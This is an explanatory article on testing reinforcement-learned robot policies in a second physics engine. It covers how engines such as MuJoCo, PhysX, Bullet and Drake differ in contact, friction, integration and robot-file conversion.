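# Cross-engine validation of robot policies in physics simulation

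## What cross-engine validation is and why it is done

Cross-engine validation tests whether a robot controller trained in one physics engine still does its job in a different one without retraining. A physics engine is the software that computes how simulated bodies move and touch. Papers and software guides often call this test sim-to-sim or sim2sim transfer. Engineers normally run it after training and before putting the controller on a real machine.

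Policies are tested in a second engine because every engine gets some physics wrong. A controller trained for a long time in one engine may depend on that engine's mistakes, and its training score would not show it. Since 2009, roboticists have used several engines to guard against the errors of any one, but the common practice today is simply to train in one engine and check in another.

### How a robot policy learns in simulation

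A policy is the learned controller, a function that takes in observations such as joint angles and body tilt and outputs motor commands. Today it is usually a neural network. The task designer also defines a reward, a number that the policy receives at each moment. A walking robot might receive a high reward for moving at the requested speed and a low one for falling over.

Reinforcement learning is trial and error on that number. The policy acts, the learning algorithm records the reward that followed, and it adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected return of the policy π,

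$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

which is the reward $r_t$ added up over an attempt and averaged over many attempts. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training a robot policy takes an enormous number of attempts, so researchers commonly train in simulation and transfer the result to the robot (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*). A simulator, which combines an engine with robot models, sensors and an interface, can run thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor, and falls in simulation don't damage hardware.

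### What an engine does in one time step

A physics engine cuts time into small steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines two manipulation benchmarks, one with steps of 4 milliseconds and the other with steps of 2 milliseconds. In both, each policy action spans tens of steps.

Each time step begins with collision detection, in which the engine lists the pairs of shapes that touch or overlap. A numerical method called the solver then works out the contact forces. For a foot on the floor, these are an upward force that keeps the foot from sinking in and a friction force that resists sliding. In the last stage, integration, the engine turns the forces into accelerations and moves every body forward by one time step.

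The documentation chapter MuJoCo's *Computation* puts the physics into one equation:

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f.$$

Here M is the robot's inertia, v its joint velocities, c the gravitational, Coriolis and centrifugal forces, and τ the forces from sources such as motors and springs. The contact forces are f, and J translates between joints and contact points. Well-established algorithms compute everything except f, which is harder to find, and engines use different contact equations for it. Once the solver has found f, the equation gives the acceleration. In the simplest scheme, with a step of length h, the engine adds h times the acceleration to the velocity, then h times the velocity to the position.

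### The engines

These names come up throughout the literature:

- MuJoCo is a free, open-source engine from Google DeepMind, made for research in robotics and related fields, and a frequent choice for the second engine in a test.
- PhysX is NVIDIA's engine. It runs inside Isaac Gym, an older tool for training thousands of robots on one graphics card, inside Isaac Sim, a full simulator with cameras and other sensors, and inside Isaac Lab, the training framework on top of Isaac Sim that succeeded Isaac Gym.
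- Bullet is an open-source engine for games and robotics, which researchers mostly use through its Python module, PyBullet.
- Drake is an open-source toolbox for modelling and controlling robots, with an engine of its own, begun at MIT and now developed mainly by the Toyota Research Institute.
- Genesis is an open-source simulator from late 2024 that combines solvers for rigid bodies, soft materials and fluids.
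- Newton is an open-source engine that Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA develop together, and which the Linux Foundation (2025) took under its roof. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026 with several solvers, among them MuJoCo Warp, as Çelebi (2026) reported.

Changing simulators does not always change the physics engine. SAPIEN, a simulator for manipulation research, and Isaac Lab both use PhysX, so a policy moved between them stays on the same engine. The engine can also change within one simulator, since Isaac Lab 3.0 can run the same robot code on either PhysX or Newton. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, Newton's MuJoCo solver uses MuJoCo's own collision detection by default, so moving a policy from MuJoCo to Newton with that solver comes close to testing it on the same engine.

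### Why training finds an engine's errors

Write $R_A(\pi)$ for the return of a policy in engine A, and $R_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for what the same policy would earn on the real robot. Call the difference $e_A(\pi)$, the engine's error as it affects this policy. Then

$$R_A(\pi) = R_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e_A(\pi).$$

The learning algorithm receives only the left-hand side, so it cannot distinguish a change that raises $e_A$ by ten points from one that makes the robot ten points better at its task, and it keeps either one. Over millions of attempts, it will probably find some of the cases where $e_A$ is large. A simulator exploit is behaviour that earns reward only because the engine computes some physics wrongly.

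*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case in which Baker and colleagues had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls, so the hiders benefited from getting rid of the ramps. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into the corner of the play area at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of reach. The rules of the game allowed this, and the only fault was in the contact computation.

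*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports figures for a related case, in which the simulators are neural networks fitted to recordings of a walking robot rather than physics engines. In the simulators built from a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 practice episodes ended in a fall. The policies trained there fell in all 80 episodes when run in a physics engine. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks could not learn what a fall looks like, and training drove the policies into situations where the networks failed to predict falls.

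Sometimes a simulator's weak point is visible in its equations beforehand. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a robotic fish in MuJoCo's simplified fluid model, where thrust grows with the square of the tail's speed and the tail's speed is proportional to amplitude times frequency. A wide stroke once a second therefore gives the same thrust as a stroke a tenth as wide ten times a second. The model leaves out the vortices through which real fins push water. A policy with free control of the motor came to favor the fast flutter, and only 44% of its tail-velocity power lay below 4 hertz, the highest frequency at which the team had fitted the model to measurements. They never ran that policy on the physical robot, so it is unknown whether the flutter would have failed in water. The policy they deployed had a built-in frequency limit.

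Engineers usually guard against an inaccurate simulator with domain randomization. They randomly vary friction, mass and other parameters during training, so that the policy has to cope with a range of values. This helps a good deal when the simulator's parameter values are wrong, but less when its equations are wrong, because the engine stays the same throughout. If the fish's fluid coefficients are varied by 20%, for example, thrust still grows with the square of tail speed, so a flutter and a stroke with the same tail speed still produce the same thrust.

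### The logic of the test

If a behaviour depends on an error in engine A, it should stop working in an engine B that does not have the error. In the notation above,

$$R_A(\pi) - R_B(\pi) = e_A(\pi) - e_B(\pi).$$

Cross-engine validation compares a policy's results in two physics engines, so it doesn't require a real robot. Without real-robot results for reference, though, it can't detect an error of the same size in both engines, because the error cancels out.

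The policy has to stay unchanged, because retraining it in B could make it pick up B's errors instead. The comparison has to use scores or behaviour over many episodes, because the robot's motions in the two engines will never match step for step. According to the MuJoCo documentation, even small numerical differences become significant over time once there is contact, in every rigid-body simulator.

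Engines have errors of their own. Zhou and colleagues traced one to PhysX 5.3.1, where a fixed threshold in the collision detection produces a false overlap of about two centimetres between a can and the thin wall of its basket. The solver removes the overlap in a single step, which throws the can out. When they set the can down in 300 resting poses, PhysX ejected the can from 91% of them and MuJoCo from 5%. No policy had learned to exploit this fault, which instead made policies fail when they should have succeeded. Part of the difference between the engines comes from settings, since shortening one MuJoCo time constant from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised MuJoCo's share to 42%.

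An exploit is only one possible reason for a policy to fail in the second engine. The policy may instead be fragile, tuned so closely to one set of conditions that any small change makes it fail. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) appears to report such a case. Policies trained in Isaac Gym were tested in a simulator based on AGX Dynamics, a commercial engine, and on a real excavator. The success rate was above 90% in both with full domain randomization, but stayed below 20% when the parameters that mattered for the task were not randomized. Since wider randomization fixed the problem, the result suggests fragility more than an exploit that only Isaac Gym's physics allowed.

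The other possibility is a mistake in moving the policy. Such a failure has nothing to do with the policy's quality, but it could easily look like a serious exploit. Two engines may list the same robot's joints in a different order, so a command for the knee goes to the hip. Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* names this as the main difficulty. Physics settings can also cause failures. Isaac Gym sets the inertia of a motor's rotor to zero by default. *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged robots, reports that the same setting causes failure in MuJoCo, while none of the reported runs failed with a small positive value. In *∇Mimic* (2026), a study of humanoid control, turning on collisions between the robot's own limbs lowered one policy's score from 0.87 to 0.75 within a single engine. When other policies in that study were moved between two engines with matched settings, their scores changed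 by at most 0.001.

All of this assumes that the second engine is right where the first is wrong, which may not be true. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran one policy for a four-legged robot with an arm in both Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The body swung from side to side in Isaac Gym, and the feet slid in MuJoCo while the robot stood still. Tuning MuJoCo's friction reduced the sliding but made the grip unrealistic. A fault in the test engine can lower a sound policy's score, as it would for a can-placing policy tested in PhysX 5.3.1.

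A behaviour that passes in both engines may be sound, or it may rely on an error that both engines make. For instance, most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*). The shared error may also lie outside the engines. The hide-and-seek agents also learned to surf across the floor on top of boxes, because the set-up let them apply a force to themselves whether or not they stood on the ground. If that rule were copied faithfully into another engine, the surfing would work there too. A pass is therefore stronger evidence that the behaviour is sound when the two simulations have less in common.

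### Between training and hardware trials

Aljalbout and colleagues' six-step recipe for getting a policy onto a robot goes straight from training in simulation to evaluation in the real world. Cross-engine validation fits between those two steps. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained policies for the humanoid TOCABI in Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo before moving to the robot. The instructions for Berkeley Humanoid Lite, another humanoid, place the MuJoCo check directly after training. In its Isaac Lab guide, NVIDIA calls the step essential and writes that policies which pass are "much more likely to succeed on real robots", but gives no figures for this.

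Researchers validate a policy in a second engine before trying it on hardware mostly because hardware trials are laborious and risky. A trial needs a robot, a place to run it and people to watch it, and a policy that has learned to depend on errors in the simulator's physics can damage the machine or hurt someone nearby. Maloney and colleagues tested their robotic fish in an outdoor pool with an overhead camera and placed the targets by hand. Their fixed-target results come from 30 runs. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues could score one policy over 2,060 episodes.

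Running the policy in the second engine also takes far less computing than training did. lav2's *Sim2Sim*, a guide from a small software project, describes users who train on shared servers and then replay the policy in MuJoCo on their own machines. NVIDIA's *Sim-to-MuJoCo Transfer* tool requires no new code for each task. The user exports the policy with a description of its inputs and outputs, downloads a MuJoCo model of the robot, and starts the run.

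Cross-engine validation takes more work when nobody has already built a good model of the robot for the second engine. Morgenstein (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, warns that values measured and tuned for one simulator, such as rotor inertia and joint friction, may not carry over to another. A team may then have to repeat much of that work for each engine, which he sees as a reason why teams stay locked into the simulator they started with.

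## Why physics engines disagree about the same robot

Two engines that load the same robot model produce nearly the same motion while the robot is in the air. Apart from mismatched motor settings, most of the disagreement begins when two bodies touch.

Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other and from microscopic bumps that deform and interlock. Nobody can simulate this at the scale of a robot, as Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*. Engines instead use rules that describe the effects of contact, which keeps bodies from passing through each other and removes energy when they slide. Mechanics has three such rules for rigid bodies. Bullet, PhysX, MuJoCo and Drake each alter at least one, but they don't all alter the same one.

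### The three laws of rigid contact

At a single contact point, such as a toe on the floor, $\varphi$ is the distance between toe and floor, $u_n$ is the speed at which they separate, and $u_t$ is the toe's velocity along the floor. The contact force has an upward part $f_n$, the normal force, and a friction part $f_t$ along the floor. At the end of a time step of length $h$, the distance is about $\varphi + h u_n$.

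The Signorini condition covers pressing. The floor can push the toe but never pull it, and it can push only if the two are touching:

$$0 \le f_n \;\perp\; (\varphi + h u_n) \ge 0.$$

The sign ⊥ means that the product of the two quantities is zero, so there can be a force only when there is no gap.

Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple μ of the normal force:

$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n.$$

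The forces that this law allows, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a round cone called the friction cone. With a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a load of 100 N, friction can reach 60 N in any direction along the surface.

The maximum dissipation principle says what friction does once the toe slides. It uses the whole limit and points straight against the motion:

$$f_t = -\mu f_n \, \frac{u_t}{\|u_t\|} \quad \text{when } u_t \neq 0.$$

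If the toe isn't sliding, friction takes whatever value inside the cone holds it still.

### Why engines change the laws

Each law is simple, but an engine has to satisfy all of them at every contact at once. The force at each contact depends on the motion, which in turn depends on the force. Every contact can separate, stick or slide, so eight contacts allow 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and the engine must also find the direction of any sliding. The contacts affect one another because a push at one foot moves the body and therefore the other feet.

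Beker and colleagues show that if the engine knew each slip direction and friction limit beforehand, it would only have to solve one convex problem. A convex problem is like a landscape with a single valley, where an algorithm that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point from any start. Without that knowledge, the problem is not convex, and no known algorithm solves it in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the number of contacts. It may also have several solutions. For a box standing on its four corners, the laws fix the total upward force but not how it is divided among the corners.

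Most engines therefore relax a law to get a problem they can solve quickly and reliably. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, sort the common models by the laws they keep:

| Contact model | Laws it keeps | What it gives up | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity problem | Signorini | the round friction cone, maximum dissipation | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART |
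| Cone complementarity problem | Coulomb, maximum dissipation | Signorini while a contact slides | MuJoCo, Drake |
| RaiSim's own model | Signorini, Coulomb | maximum dissipation | RaiSim |
| Full problem | all three | guaranteed convergence | Dojo, Kamino |

ODE and DART are older open-source engines, and RaiSim is a closed-source one popular for legged robots. Dojo and Kamino are designed to satisfy the full laws. Kamino runs on graphics processors and is one of the solvers in Newton. Beker and colleagues caution that every simulator customises its contact routine, so assignments like this give only the nearest textbook match. The match for PhysX is loose.

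### How four engines compute contact forces

Bullet replaces the friction cone with a flat-sided pyramid, which makes every condition linear. Its usual solver, projected Gauss-Seidel, handles the contacts one at a time. At each contact, it adjusts the normal force until the toe stops moving into the floor, setting the force to zero if it would otherwise pull the toe down. It then adjusts friction to stop the sliding, reducing it to the limit if it is too large. The solver repeats this sweep through the contacts until the forces settle or it reaches a maximum number of sweeps.

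Solving contacts one at a time takes little compute, but a change at one contact takes many sweeps to reach the others. In one test by Le Lidec and colleagues, a cube of 1,000 kg rested on a cube of one gram. The contact-by-contact solvers reached their limit of 10,000 iterations without converging, while solvers that treat all contacts together handled the case. A robot squeezing a light object poses a milder version of this problem. If the solver reaches its limit before converging, the forces are wrong, and a policy could learn to exploit the error by pressing its fingers into the object, or the object into a wall. Testing the policy in an engine that solves all contacts together should remove that advantage.

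Contact-by-contact solvers also produce spurious internal forces. For a cube at rest, they computed forces along the floor that pulled the corner contacts against one another, though the cube's motion was still correct. But a policy that uses force sensors in the robot's feet would receive different readings in another engine, even if the robot stood the same way.

PhysX has two solvers, projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS) and temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS). TGS splits the time step into substeps and works through them as it iterates. Isaac Gym uses TGS, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey that compares the engines used for robot hands. The choice of solver affects friction, since TGS updates it in every iteration, while PGS by default updates it only in the last three position iterations, according to NVIDIA's documentation. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*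 also mentions reports that joint friction differs between the two solvers.

PhysX uses patch friction by default with either solver. It groups neighbouring contact points into a patch and applies friction at a few anchor points instead of at every contact. Users could once switch to friction at every contact point, but NVIDIA's *Migrating From PhysX SDK 5.5 to 5.6* lists those options as removed, so some older advice no longer works. For example, when users of the game engine Unity, which runs on PhysX, found uneven friction under a box, Unity explained that patch friction picks only two of the four contacts and recommended one of the removed options. A forum thread on a much older version, *Unusual friction coefficient behaviour in PhysX 3.4*, describes patch friction that was too strong and a remedy, halving the coefficient, that may well be wrong for a current version.

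MuJoCo keeps all the contacts in one convex problem. Its forces f are the ones inside the friction cones that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f^{T}(A+R)f + f^{T}(a_u - a_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here A describes how a force at one contact accelerates all the contact points, and $a_u$ is their acceleration without contact forces. A virtual spring and damper determine $a_{\text{ref}}$, the acceleration that pushes overlapping bodies apart. R, a small positive number for each contact, guarantees a single solution. MuJoCo's default solver is Newton's method, which updates all contacts together and usually needs few iterations.

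R makes contacts soft because it penalizes large forces. The solver therefore applies slightly less force than a rigid contact would need, so a loaded contact sinks in and one that should stick creeps. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers, which slides downward however hard the fingers press. The same effect may explain why the feet of the four-legged robot with an arm slid in MuJoCo while it stood still. MuJoCo has an optional pass called NoSlip that recomputes friction with R set to zero, but its documentation warns of occasional instability. Abuelsamen notes that MuJoCo Warp, the version for graphics processors, omits this pass. A grasping policy trained in PhysX could therefore lose its grip on an object in MuJoCo Warp even if it hadn't exploited a flaw in PhysX.

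Drake's SAP solver solves the same kind of convex problem as MuJoCo, also with Newton's method. The main difference is that softness in Drake represents a spring and damper at the contact, so stiffness is a property of the material. Le Lidec and colleagues consider this more physical than MuJoCo's choice, which they describe as a numerical trick to make the problem easier to solve.

### Grip that depends on direction

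The shape of the friction limit can be worth a lot to a policy. Take the toe with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a load of 100 N, and lay two axes, x and y, along the floor. An engine that limits friction separately along each axis allows 60 N in x and another 60 N in y. Along the diagonal, the two add up to

$$\sqrt{60^2 + 60^2} \approx 85\ \text{N},$$

which is 41% more than Coulomb's law permits. A pyramid that fits inside the cone has the opposite fault. It limits the sum of the two components to 60 N, so along the diagonal each can be only 30 N, and together they give 42 N.

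| Shape | Limit | Grip along an axis | Grip along the diagonal | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-shaped pyramid | each component up to 60 N | 60 N | 85 N | Bullet's sequential-impulse solver, ODE's QuickStep |
| Round cone | total up to 60 N | 60 N | 60 N | Drake's SAP, MuJoCo's elliptic setting |
| Inscribed pyramid | components sum to at most 60 N | 60 N | 42 N | MuJoCo's pyramidal setting |

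Suppose a robot earns reward for setting off quickly and needs 75 N from this toe to do so. In an engine with the box-shaped limit, the toe slips if the robot pushes straight along an axis but holds if the robot turns by 45 degrees. Reinforcement learning would easily find this and produce a robot that always sets off diagonally. In an engine with a round cone, the toe slips in every direction at 75 N, which exposes the exploit. The size of the advantage depends on how the training engine orients its friction axes. If they turn with the direction of sliding, for instance, the policy can't simply line itself up with a corner.

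An inscribed pyramid would also expose the exploit, but it can fail a sound policy. A robot that needs 55 N of friction along the diagonal would slip, even though Coulomb's law allows that force. A policy trained with the inscribed pyramid gains nothing by favouring diagonals and will have more grip than it needs in most other engines. Testing a Bullet-trained policy in MuJoCo can therefore reveal problems that testing a MuJoCo-trained policy in Bullet would not.

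The friction setting is worth checking because an engine's name does not always identify the shape of its friction limit. Beker and colleagues report a box-shaped limit for Bullet's sequential-impulse solver, but PyBullet has a switch for cone friction. Newton's MuJoCo solver defaults to a pyramid, which the user or the model can override. NVIDIA's *MJWarp Solver*, a guide to running MuJoCo Warp in Isaac Lab, lists both the pyramid and the cone as options. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* says that the engine uses a pyramid and calls the resulting dependence on direction slight. A four-edged pyramid inscribed in the cone would reduce the friction limit along the diagonal by 29%.

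PhysX is hard to place in the table. NVIDIA says its TGS solver works with the combined impulse along both friction axes, which suggests a round friction limit. With projected Gauss-Seidel, by contrast, NVIDIA says asymmetries can appear as a contact changes between sticking and sliding. Published classifications that give PhysX a friction pyramid may therefore be wrong for TGS, the solver that robot learning mostly uses.

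A friction pyramid also bends the path of a sliding object. The rule of maximum dissipation favours the largest available friction force, so it draws the force toward the corners of the pyramid. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a cube along the x-axis under a pyramid model, it drifted sideways. A policy trained with this model to push objects to a target would learn to correct for the drift and miss in an engine that has none.

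### Contact across a gap

The convex models of MuJoCo and Drake get rid of the difficult part of the problem by dropping a term that keeps sliding and separation apart. Without it, a sliding contact has to satisfy

$$\frac{\varphi}{h} + u_n = \mu \|u_t\|,$$

where the full laws would have zero on the right. Once the motion has settled and the toe is no longer rising, $u_n$ is zero and the gap is

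$$\varphi = h \, \mu \, \|u_t\|.$$

With a time step of 5 ms and a friction coefficient of 1, a toe sliding at 0.5 m/s is held up by the floor without touching it, leaving a gap of 2.5 mm. The gap shrinks to 0.5 mm at a time step of 1 ms and disappears when the toe stops sliding.

A policy that drags its feet could benefit from a 2.5 mm gap between its toes and the floor. Its toes would pass over a 2 mm high cable or tile edge that would catch a real toe, so the policy would never learn to lift them. In an engine that keeps the Signorini condition, such as Bullet, the toe would hit the edge if the test scene contains one. On a perfectly flat floor, the gap alone might change the score very little.

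When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a sliding cube under the convex model, it began to bounce, and its energy clearly diverged from the value they had calculated by hand. Only the full laws matched that value closely. When they dragged a 1 kg cube with a force that grew to 20 N over one second, the error in its path was proportional to the time step. They add that roboticists still disagree about whether the effect matters.

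The effect is somewhat different in MuJoCo, which generates a contact force only when the distance between surfaces is below a margin that the user sets for each shape. With a margin of zero, nothing can hover, but a toe that has sunk into the floor rises slightly when it starts to slide. According to the documentation, this is realistic because an object resting on a soft surface should rise slightly when pushed sideways. The 2.5 mm gap therefore occurs only in engines, or MuJoCo models with a wide margin, where contacts become active before the surfaces meet.

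### How far a foot sinks

If a contact acts like a spring, its penetration depth at rest is the load divided by the stiffness. A robot of about 30 kg standing on four feet puts about 75 N on each. At a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, each foot sinks by 7.5 mm, and at 50,000 N/m, by 1.5 mm.

Six millimetres may determine whether a swinging foot clears the ground. A softer floor also stores more energy. If a foot lands with 750 N, ten times its resting load, the softer spring stores 28 J and the stiffer one less than 6 J. Lifting the whole robot 10 cm takes 29 J. If the damping is low enough to return most of the stored energy, a policy can learn to time its jumps to the rebound. It will then jump too low in an engine with a stiffer floor.

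MuJoCo does not define its floor by a stiffness in newtons per metre. Its settings are an impedance d, between 0 and 1, and a spring constant k in units of acceleration per metre. For a single contact the resulting acceleration is approximately

$$a = d \, a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\, a_u.$$

When a body rests at depth δ, its acceleration is zero, gravity alone would give it −g, and the spring contributes kδ. Solving for the depth gives

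$$\delta = \frac{(1-d)\,g}{d\,k}.$$

The depth does not depend on the body's mass. With d = 0.9 and k = 2,500 per second squared, a 5 kg body and a 50 kg body both sink 0.44 mm. On a floor made of springs, the heavier body would sink ten times as far as the lighter one.

MuJoCo's documentation correctly notes, in defense of soft contact, that every real material gives way a little, that robot feet and fingertips are often soft by design, and that rigid contact is itself only an approximation. But a floor whose stiffness grows with the weight of the robot on it doesn't describe any particular material, and Le Lidec and colleagues seem to be right about this. A user can tune d and k so that one robot sinks by the correct amount, but has to retune them for a robot of a different weight.

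Abuelsamen reaches a related conclusion, that penetration depth is a number somebody chose, not a property of the engine. He also warns against comparing published depths, because they come from different set-ups. For example, MuJoCo let a falling humanoid sink tens of millimetres into the floor in a test where Dojo kept it above the floor, while the much smaller depths published for Drake are calculated limits for a point mass at rest.

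### What the contact model does to a walking robot

Le Lidec and colleagues also simulated a robot, the 12-joint quadruped Solo. They programmed the contact models themselves in a single framework with shared collision detection, so any difference had to come from the contact calculation. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On terrain with bumps of about 10 cm and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under the convex model and RaiSim's model soon diverged from the speed under the full laws.

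The relaxations mostly change what happens during sliding, and feet barely slide on flat, high-friction ground, so a cross-engine test there will miss many contact exploits. A slippery floor makes a better test. The experiment used a controller that plans its steps from a model, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A learned policy might do worse than these results suggest, even on easy ground, because it will learn to slide if sliding increases its reward in the training engine.

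Robot hands are harder to simulate than legs. A grasp consists of many lasting contacts, all close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Under these conditions, solvers with capped iterations leave large errors and soft contacts creep.

### Time steps and integrators

In an older benchmark described by Abuelsamen, Erez and colleagues had a simulated arm and hand with 35 joints grip a capsule, and measured the largest time step at which the hand kept its hold. This limit differed by a factor of 500 across four engines, from milliseconds down to tens of microseconds. MuJoCo tolerated the longest steps, but its own developers ran the test and conceded that better tuning might help the gaming engines.

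A long time step can let bodies pass through each other. An object moving at 10 m/s covers 5 cm in a 5 ms step, so it can be in front of a 2 cm wall at one step and behind it at the next, and the engine detects no overlap. A policy that throws or swings things may learn to exploit this. A test engine with a shorter step will stop the object, but one that uses the same step and checks for collisions only at the end of each step may let it through too.

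Stiff springs limit the step as well. If an engine computes a spring's force from the position at the start of the step, the simulation becomes unstable above roughly

$$h = \frac{2}{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}.$$

For a 0.2 kg foot, the longest stable time step is 4 ms on a floor with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m and about 9 ms on a softer floor of 10,000 N/m. Engineers who want long steps for fast training are therefore tempted to soften the floor, which makes the feet sink further.

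Engines also disagree because they use different integrators. Most use semi-implicit Euler, a simple scheme that updates velocity and then position. MuJoCo now has five integrators. The recommended one, implicitfast, accounts for how damping and similar forces change during the step. The older Euler option remains for compatibility. The newest, discrete, arrived in September 2026 and computes contact forces and motion in a single operation. It stays stable with stiff springs at long time steps but slightly damps the motion.

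A poor integrator can add energy to a simulation. If it handles the gyroscopic forces on a fast-spinning, unevenly shaped body too crudely, the body speeds up without being pushed. In MuJoCo's example of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope, the Euler integrator quickly diverges, while implicitfast works well. A policy rewarded for throwing far or spinning an object could come to depend on this spurious energy, which it would lose in an engine with a better integrator, or in the same engine after one setting is changed. Newton's MuJoCo solver uses implicitfast by default, so a policy from an older MuJoCo model may run under a different integrator there, even though the contact equations are nearly the same.

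### Collision shapes

Engines often calculate contact with simpler shapes than the ones they draw on screen. A common choice is the convex hull, the shape of a tight wrapping around the object. The hull of a mug has no opening, so the simulated mug has an invisible lid. A policy might learn to push the mug down or drag it by pressing on that lid. On screen, the fingertip would appear above the mug without touching it.

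An engine that represents the mug's hollow interior can expose this exploit. According to Abuelsamen, PhysX 5 can compute contact for hollow rigid bodies from a signed distance field, a map of how far each point in space lies from the surface, and PhysX 4 cannot. Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab can differ here even though both run on PhysX. But if an engineer exports the mug with its convex hull and loads the same file into a second engine, the hull still covers the opening and the exploit still works.

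Engines may find different contact points even when the shapes are identical. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison by Erleben in which none of eight methods for generating contact points was right in every test case. Contact points are hardest to find at sharp edges and corners, and no contact solver can correct a wrong point or direction in its input. The ramp that went through the wall in the hide-and-seek game looks like a fault of this kind. Such exploits are probably among the easiest to catch, since they tend to need a precise position and a particular algorithm.

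Engines also have to remove overlap, whatever its cause, and they do so at different speeds. Bullet and ODE have a parameter for the fraction of the overlap to remove per step, so a value of 0.5 aims to halve it each time. MuJoCo uses its spring and damper. Removing all the overlap in one step can fling the bodies apart, as happened to the can in PhysX. A policy that has learned to jam the robot's foot into a corner and use the force that ejects it will get a much weaker push from an engine that removes overlap gradually.

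### Joint coordinates

Engines describe a jointed robot in one of two ways. In maximal coordinates, every link is a free body, and the solver applies forces to hold the joints together. In generalised coordinates, the engine stores only the joint angles and the position of the base, so the links can't separate. A quadruped with 12 hinges has 13 links, so it has 78 velocities in maximal coordinates and needs 60 constraints to hold it together, while in generalised coordinates it has 18 velocities and needs none of those constraints.

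In an engine that uses maximal coordinates, joints open slightly under load if the solver stops early. A policy could use this to stretch a leg beyond its real length or to store energy in the joint like a spring. Neither works in an engine with generalised coordinates. ODE and Bullet began with maximal coordinates, while MuJoCo and DART used generalised ones from the start. Bullet has since made generalised coordinates its default, as Le Lidec and colleagues note, so this difference matters less than it used to.

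Engines that use generalised coordinates still need a constraint to close the loop in robots with closed loops, such as a leg in which two parallel rods drive the ankle, because joint angles alone can't describe a loop. NVIDIA reports that some of these loops become unstable in PhysX, and suggests shorter time steps, more solver iterations or a different solver.

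## Carrying a policy from one engine to another

A policy network takes in one unlabeled list of numbers and returns another. To test the policy in a second engine, somebody has to rebuild both lists exactly as they were in training and connect them to a robot with the same masses, motors and shapes. If the fourth number was the right hip angle in training but is the right knee angle in the second engine, the network still produces an output, the engine still simulates it, and the robot falls over without any error message. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen et al., 2026), which describes NVIDIA's workflow for training humanoid robots, calls such mistakes "silent bugs".

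Silent bugs can arise even when the physics engine stays the same. In *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid that worked in Isaac Lab but failed in Isaac Sim. Both simulators ran on PhysX, and the user had already matched the observations and actions. The test program was adapted from an example for another humanoid, the H1, so a leftover setting, such as a motor gain or the control rate, may have caused the failure.

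### Converting the robot file

Robot models come in several file formats. URDF belongs to the ROS robotics software, MJCF is MuJoCo's format, and Isaac Sim uses USD. These formats don't all hold the same information. Standard URDF has no entry for armature, the extra inertia a joint has because the motor's rotor turns with it, so a model converted from URDF usually has zero armature unless the user supplies a value.

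Conversion can also change the robot, as Isaac Lab's migration guide for version 3.0 shows. One option merges links connected by fixed joints, so a foot bolted to a shin becomes part of the shin link, which takes on its mass and shapes. A program that looks for the foot by name or by its position in the list of links then finds nothing or the wrong part. Older versions could also replace cylinders with capsules, which have rounded ends. Version 3.0 can't, so the same URDF file may produce differently shaped limbs depending on the version used to convert it.

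Some physics settings are not in the task's configuration file and are easy to miss. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* lists several whose defaults differ between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, although both use PhysX. Isaac Gym limits a body's rotation to 64 radians per second and Isaac Sim to 100. Isaac Gym applies no angular damping, while Isaac Sim applies 0.05, which slows a free body's spin by about 5% every second. This damping hardly matters for walking, but it could matter for a policy that throws things.

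### Joint and link order

According to NVIDIA, Isaac Gym lists a robot's joints in depth-first order and Isaac Sim lists them in breadth-first order. The joints form a tree that starts at the body. Depth-first order follows one limb to its end before starting the next, while breadth-first order lists the joints nearest the body on every limb, then the next ones out.

Take a toy robot with two legs, each with a hip, a knee and an ankle:

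| Slot | Depth-first engine | Breadth-first engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left hip | left hip |
| 2 | left knee | right hip |
| 3 | left ankle | left knee |
| 4 | right hip | right knee |
| 5 | right knee | left ankle |
| 6 | right ankle | right ankle |

Suppose the policy trained in the depth-first engine now runs in the breadth-first one. To lift the left foot, it commands 0.8 radians at the left knee and zero everywhere else, so its output is (0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0). In the breadth-first engine, slot 2 belongs to the right hip, so the right leg, which is carrying the robot's weight, swings by 0.8 radians and the robot falls.

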